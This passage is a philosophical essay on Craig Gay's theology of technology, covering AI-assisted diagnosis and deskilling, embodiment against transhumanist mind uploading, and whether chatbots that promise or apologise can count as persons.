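The benefit is less certain in colonoscopy. A study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found 47% fewer cancers 6 to 36 months after colonoscopies done in the AI era than after earlier ones, but other things may also have improved between the two periods. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

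Gay could reply that patients need skilled doctors to catch the machine's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave some protection, but less than one might hope. The need to catch mistakes is a good reason to keep skilled people for now, but it weakens as the machine improves, and it is a different argument from the one Gay began with.

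A reply closer to Gay's own view is that more than the result matters. He judges a technology by whether it helps people become more themselves, and by that standard a doctor who can no longer diagnose has lost something, even if the patient does well. But the patient's good also matters by that standard. Watts reports that Gay accepts that loving one's neighbour often means relieving suffering, though he adds that God often meets people in their suffering. Denying patients an accurate test so that doctors can preserve their skills would be hard to reconcile with loving those patients.

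Gay's approval of writing makes the reply harder still. He recalls in his book that Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories. People who can write things down probably do memorise less, but Gay thinks literacy was worth having. His view implies that losing a skill can be worthwhile, so he needs a way to tell which skills people should refuse to give up.

People can keep much of the skill without giving up the machine. Teaching hospitals already let trainees treat patients under supervision, partly so that there will be good doctors later. Similarly, a doctor could settle on a diagnosis before looking at the machine's. Sánchez recommends forming one's own hypotheses first, though nobody has shown that this preserves skill. The patient would lose very little, and Gay's argument supports this practice much better than it supports leaving the machine off. But the financial pressure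 Gay describes would work against it. If a resident with the machine does better than an expert without it, a hospital has less reason to pay for the years it takes to train an expert.

### The Eucharist as a remedy

Gay looks for a remedy in worship, and ends his book with an epilogue on the Eucharist, the shared meal of bread and wine in which Christians remember the death and resurrection of Jesus. Because he believes in the incarnation, he thinks this bodily act can teach people to value ordinary bodily life again. He also follows Borgmann, who called the stove a "focus" because it gathered the household around it. The Eucharist similarly gathers people, who have to be there to eat and drink together.

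Bass doubts that this is enough. Someone who takes part once a week or once a month will probably keep their appetite for mastery, and Bass notes that Gay admits this about himself. Bass wants Christians to add daily disciplines, which the writer Michael Sacasas calls "digital asceticism", rooted in Sabbath rest, solitude and life in community. Gay has some sympathy with this. In the 2019 interview he recommended Andy Crouch's practice of fasting from technology, because people don't realise how addicted they are until they go without it for a while.

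Bass's criticism is right by Gay's own reasoning. If capacities fade when people don't exercise them, an hour on Sunday can't make up for the rest of the week. But Bass's disciplines wouldn't keep a doctor good at diagnosis either. They might make the doctor want to stay good at it, but the doctor would still need to diagnose patients regularly without help, and somebody would have to pay for those working hours.

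## Persons, bodies and speech

Gay chose a shared meal as his remedy because he thinks people love God and one another through their bodies as well as in their thoughts. This belief also gives him one reason to claim that machines are not persons. Another comes from the way persons speak to one another. Both reasons are mainly theological, and he developed neither with chatbots in mind.

### Christ's body and the human future

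In his 2019 interview with Bucher, Gay starts from the Christian belief that Christ took a human body, rose from the dead in it and still has it. The New Testament calls the risen Christ the "first fruits", the part of a crop that ripens first and shows what the rest will be like, so Christians expect to rise in bodies too. Gay concludes that human fulfilment cannot lie in leaving the body, because the risen Christ shows what God wants people to become. In Regent College's *Craig Gay on Technology* (2018), he says people's destiny is to remain "fully and magnificently enfleshed".

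The resurrection supports this argument more than the birth at Bethlehem does. Gay believes Christ keeps his body for good, so he can reject the idea that it was only temporary equipment for thirty-odd years on earth. He also has a reason to value the body in the present. In a passage of the 2018 book that Watts quotes, Gay calls the body the means by which people love God and their neighbours and do their work in the world.

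Gay uses this to argue against transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits with technology. In its boldest version, people would leave the body altogether. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined that a machine could read the information in a person's brain cells and copy it to a computer, where the person would go on living as software. Doede, in *Polanyi in the Face of Transhumanism*, uses the term "pattern-identity" for the underlying assumption that a person is the pattern of activity in their nervous system, whatever material carries it. In Moravec's words, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." This assumption extends the information-processing view of thinking to personal identity.

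Gay says Christians know that such a future can't be right for human beings. Bass reports that Gay considers the outlook a kind of gnosticism, an ancient religious movement whose followers hoped to escape the body through secret knowledge.

Some transhumanists still want a body. Lorrimar (2019) points out in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that "a reinstantiated mind will need a body", and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests simulated bodies that would give uploaded people ordinary sensations. Gay could object that a simulated body has no place in the created world, which he says Christ prepared as a home for people. But a robot body would have a place in that world, so to exclude robot bodies he has to say that people need human ones. The apostle Paul complicates this by telling the Corinthians that the risen body will be greatly changed.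 Gay's argument leaves open how much a body could change and still be human.

The Yale theologian Miroslav Volf uses the incarnation in much the same way in Christianity Today's *The Transhumanist Question* (2025). He finds "beauty and goodness to being human and no more", just as there is in being an eagle or a dolphin, and he thinks God's Word made human life holy, including its limits, by sharing it. Volf explicitly allows upgrades, even tools that become part of the body, but he is concerned about their purpose. He says people want technology to give them godlike knowledge and power, whereas in Jesus God came to serve. An implant that lets a paralysed woman talk to her children easily meets Volf's standard, and it meets Gay's too, because Gay wants technology to improve people's bodily dealings with one another.

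### Persons who have no bodies

Christians believe in persons who have no bodies. In traditional teaching, angels know things, make choices and carry messages without bodies of their own. God is three persons, of whom only the Son became human. In *Learning to See with Our Ears*, Gay (2007) describes the Father, Son and Spirit as having conversed from all eternity, before any of them had a body, so he can't hold that every person must have one. Many Christians also think the souls of the dead live on without bodies until the resurrection. If they are right, a human person needs a body to be complete but can exist for a time without one.

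The argument from Christ's body concerns human persons. It gives Christians a reason not to try to become software, but it does not by itself show that a bodiless machine could not be a person. Gay could add that God and the angels are spirits, while a machine is only matter that people have arranged. But human beings are made of matter too, so he would need an argument that does not depend on the body, namely that matter becomes a person only when God gives it a soul, and that God does not give souls to machines.

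The philosopher Randall Jensen considers this possibility in *Can a Machine Be One of Us* (Reformed Journal, 2026). He distinguishes being human, which means belonging to a biological species, from being a person, somebody who deserves concern and could be a friend. His example is Rocky, the alien in the film *Project Hail Mary*, whom audiences readily accept as a person. He suggests an AI could likewise be "a very different sort of person than we are", but doesn't claim that any existing AI is one. He grants that Christians have traditionally said no machine could be a person, and asks whether people should be open to rethinking that answer, since they are a mystery to themselves. That mystery is as good a reason to distrust the impression that a particular machine is a person as it is to avoid certainty that no machine can be.

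Volf and Jensen are answering different questions, though they seem to disagree. Volf asks what human beings should try to become, and Jensen asks whether something that was never human could join them. A Christian could agree with both, and be content to be human while making friends with Rocky. Gay's argument about the body answers only Volf's question.

Other recent Christian writers are firmer about machines. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports Samuel's view that an information-processing machine cannot become conscious as its makers are. Sullivan (2026), in *Dignity vs. consciousness*, holds that human minds "not only process information" but grasp truth, goodness and beauty. Both views need a reason to think that something that processes information can't also be conscious or grasp such things, and Polanyi's followers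 disagree about whether it can. Primeau (2026), in *Logos-Like Machines*, welcomes AI as a product of God-given human creativity, yet calls it only a "superficially convincing imitation" of the human intellect.

### Dialogue, catalogue and monologue

Gay's account of speech bears more directly on whether a machine could be a person, because he applies it to God as well as to human beings. In the 2007 talk, drawn from the book he published the next year, he divides speech by its purpose. *Dialogue* is conversation for the sake of communion, which Gay considers the main purpose of words. *Catalogue* is the impersonal language of science, engineering and management. *Monologue* is speech people use to get their way, such as flattery or a sales pitch.

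The same words can be catalogue, monologue or dialogue. "This car does fifty miles to the gallon" is catalogue in an engineer's table, monologue from a dealer who wants the commission, and dialogue from a friend who knows you are short of money. Gay thinks catalogue has crowded out dialogue in modern life and so made room for monologue. He thinks people who hear manipulative talk all day become worse at listening to each other and to God. He gives no evidence that people used to listen better, and he grants that human deafness to God goes back to the Fall.

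A contrast between seeing and hearing underlies this. Gay says Greek philosophers hoped to see the order of the universe, which they called the *logos*, with the mind's eye, and did not expect it to speak to them. Modern investigators are more active and examine things in order to use them, as in the mechanical world picture. In the Bible, however, God speaks the world into being, and Abraham, Moses and Elijah learn what to do by hearing a voice. John's Gospel uses the word *logos* for someone who speaks and becomes flesh. In the discussion after the talk, Gay said that science's habit of making things visible is effective, but misleading as a guide to who people are.

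The contrast between seeing and hearing has some merit. A doctor can see that a patient has lost weight, but to learn that she is grieving, the doctor usually has to ask her and believe the answer. The contrast fails if taken literally, because deaf people who sign take in words by sight, and their conversations are as much dialogue as anyone's. Hearing has to stand for receiving what another person chooses to tell you, by whatever sense. Mars Hill Audio (2009), in its summary of an interview about the book, does describe seeing and hearing as metaphors.

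Gay thinks truthfulness matters more than accuracy in dialogue. Language is too ambiguous for perfect accuracy, but speakers can commit to trying to tell the truth and stand behind what they have said, much as Polanyi's doctor stands by a diagnosis. For Gay, the principal test of human persons is how far they treat their words as their own and are "present in them" when they speak to one another. In *Dialogue, Catalogue & Monologue*, Gay suggests that people who back away from their own words are backing away from life itself. But someone who fails the test is still a person. Habitual liars are persons, or nobody would blame them for lying. The test is better for measuring how well someone lives as a person than for deciding who is one.

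Gay grounds all this in the Trinity, the doctrine that God is one being in three persons. Because the Father, Son and Spirit have always spoken and listened to one another, Gay says that "God is conversation", in the same way that Christians say God is love. If God had been alone before the creation, conversation would be only something that God made. For Gay, people who speak truthfully with each other are taking part in something that existed before the world.

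Gay goes further and says that human beings could not have real conversation if it had not already existed in God. This is hard to accept. God had no body before the incarnation, so the same reasoning would make human bodies impossible. Jews and Muslims also believe in a God who speaks to people, but they reject the Trinity. Buber, whose language of "I and Thou" Gay borrows, was Jewish. The Trinity gives Christians a reason to value dialogue very highly, but people who don't believe in it can also think of persons as those who speak and listen to one another.

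### A chatbot that promises and apologises

Gay has not applied his account of speech to chatbots, so other people who apply his test to them are extending his argument. The talk and the book came out many years before today's chatbots. Mars Hill Audio (2026) released an interview with him called *Truth lives in language* in March 2026, but part of it had appeared before and its description nearly matches that of the 2009 interview, so it is not a new comment on AI.

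Suppose a chatbot tells a man it will remind him on Friday to take his medicine. To stand behind that promise, it would have to remember it, have the means to keep it, and answer for breaking it. Developers can supply the memory and the means by connecting the chatbot to a calendar. The reminder may then be more reliable than a friend's, but reliability is not the same as keeping one's word, since an alarm clock is reliable too.

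If Friday passes without a reminder, the chatbot may apologise fluently to the man. When a person apologises, they admit a fault and take on an obligation to do better. The chatbot may keep no record of the exchange afterwards, and it loses nothing by having let him down. If he wants somebody to answer for it, he has to complain to the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

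Gay's description of empty speech does not quite fit the chatbot's apology. Following Kierkegaard, he describes a speaker who retreats from their own words, but a chatbot with no inner life contains no one who could retreat. Paul O'Hara and Steven Umbrello, whose book *Can AI Ever Be Human?* Jensen reviews in Reformed Journal, say that with AI there is nobody there. If they are right, the apology is not a lie in the usual sense. The company may still be engaged in monologue if it made the chatbot sound sorry in order to keep customers.

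But a defender of Gay cannot assume that nobody is there, because that is what the test would have to show. Developers could give a system lasting memory, money to pay compensation, and a reputation that it would damage by breaking promises. It would then do much of what people do when they stand behind their words. Companies already sign contracts, answer in court and pay damages, though hardly anybody thinks a company is a person in Gay's sense. This outward accountability is therefore not enough for personhood, and a defender of Gay has to insist that somebody must be present in the words. That leads back to whether machines have experience or understanding, which the test does not settle.

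### Infants and people who have lost speech

A newborn cannot make promises, and a stroke or dementia can permanently take away someone's speech. Gay would surely count them all as persons, so he needs an account of personhood that does not depend on how well someone speaks, and his 2007 talk supports two different ones.

At one point Gay says that people's "capacity for dialogue" links them most closely to God and is perhaps God's greatest gift. If this capacity makes someone a person, a baby qualifies because it will learn to speak. A stroke patient who understands but can't reply probably qualifies too. Somebody with very severe brain damage from birth may never have the capacity. A defender could reply that this person belongs to a species whose members normally talk, but then being human makes someone a person, and dialogue only explains why being human matters. Basing personhood on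 this capacity is also more favorable to machines, because a chatbot already comes much closer to holding a conversation than a newborn does.

Later in the talk, Gay says that people are truly human because God has invited them into the conversation that the Father, Son and Spirit share. On this reading, someone is a person because God addresses them, whether or not they can answer. People who will never speak are therefore persons, and nobody can lose their personhood through illness. Gay also says that people respond to what God has enabled them to hear, so he may think that God gives the ability to accept the invitation along with the invitation itself. That might answer the objection that an invitation may seem to require someone able to accept it.

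Defining a person as someone God addresses suits Gay better, since he objects to judging people by their usefulness or performance. But nobody can tell by examining a machine whether God addresses it. Christians can point out that the Bible shows God calling human beings and never mentions software, but it doesn't mention Rocky either. Asking whom people address doesn't help, because Buber thought a person could say "Thou" to a tree, and children say good night to their teddy bears.

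### What a non-believer can accept

Readers who do not believe that Christ rose, or that God speaks to anyone, have no reason to accept Gay's conclusions on these grounds. Jensen makes the same complaint about O'Hara and Umbrello. He doubts they will convince materialists or transhumanists because their arguments so often reflect their Christian commitments. Gay is open about relying on theology, and says in the 2019 interview that Christians first need to remember their own.

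Some Christians reason in the opposite order. According to National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, John Paul II began with the incarnation, but Pope Leo begins his encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) with what people can recognise about human nature. The article argues that people who have lost their sense of human greatness could hardly make sense of God becoming human.

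Much of the case against leaving the body does not depend on theology. Doede draws it from Polanyi, who held that people know things by relying on their bodies, so "without body, no tacit dimension" remains. Doede thinks Polanyi might have accepted implants and other additions, since people already treat tools as parts of themselves, but would have rejected the idea of intelligence without a body.

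Lorrimar adds evidence from language. People speak of a warm welcome because they have felt warmth when somebody held them, and they say that prices are climbing because they have watched water rise as they filled a glass. An uploaded mind might keep such expressions from memory, much as people who go deaf late in life tend to keep their speech. Chatbots have never had bodies but use these expressions fluently, so using them evidently does not require a body. The evidence gives people a reason to hesitate before giving up their bodies, but it shows little about what a machine that never had one could be.

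A simpler objection to uploading does not depend on a theory of knowledge. If a computer ran a copy of your mind while you were still sitting beside it, you would not think you had moved into the computer. It is hard to see why destroying your body afterwards would change that.

A non-believer can also accept part of Gay's account of speech, that people are spoken to before they speak, by putting parents where he puts God. Parents talk to babies long before the babies can answer, and babies learn to speak partly because other people treat them as worth talking to. This doesn't show that enough talking would turn a chatbot into a person, or that no machine could ever develop in this way.

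People also don't need theology to see that someone should be accountable for a promise. If a hospital's chatbot promises to call patients back, the hospital can make a staff member responsible for the calls, whether or not the chatbot is a person.
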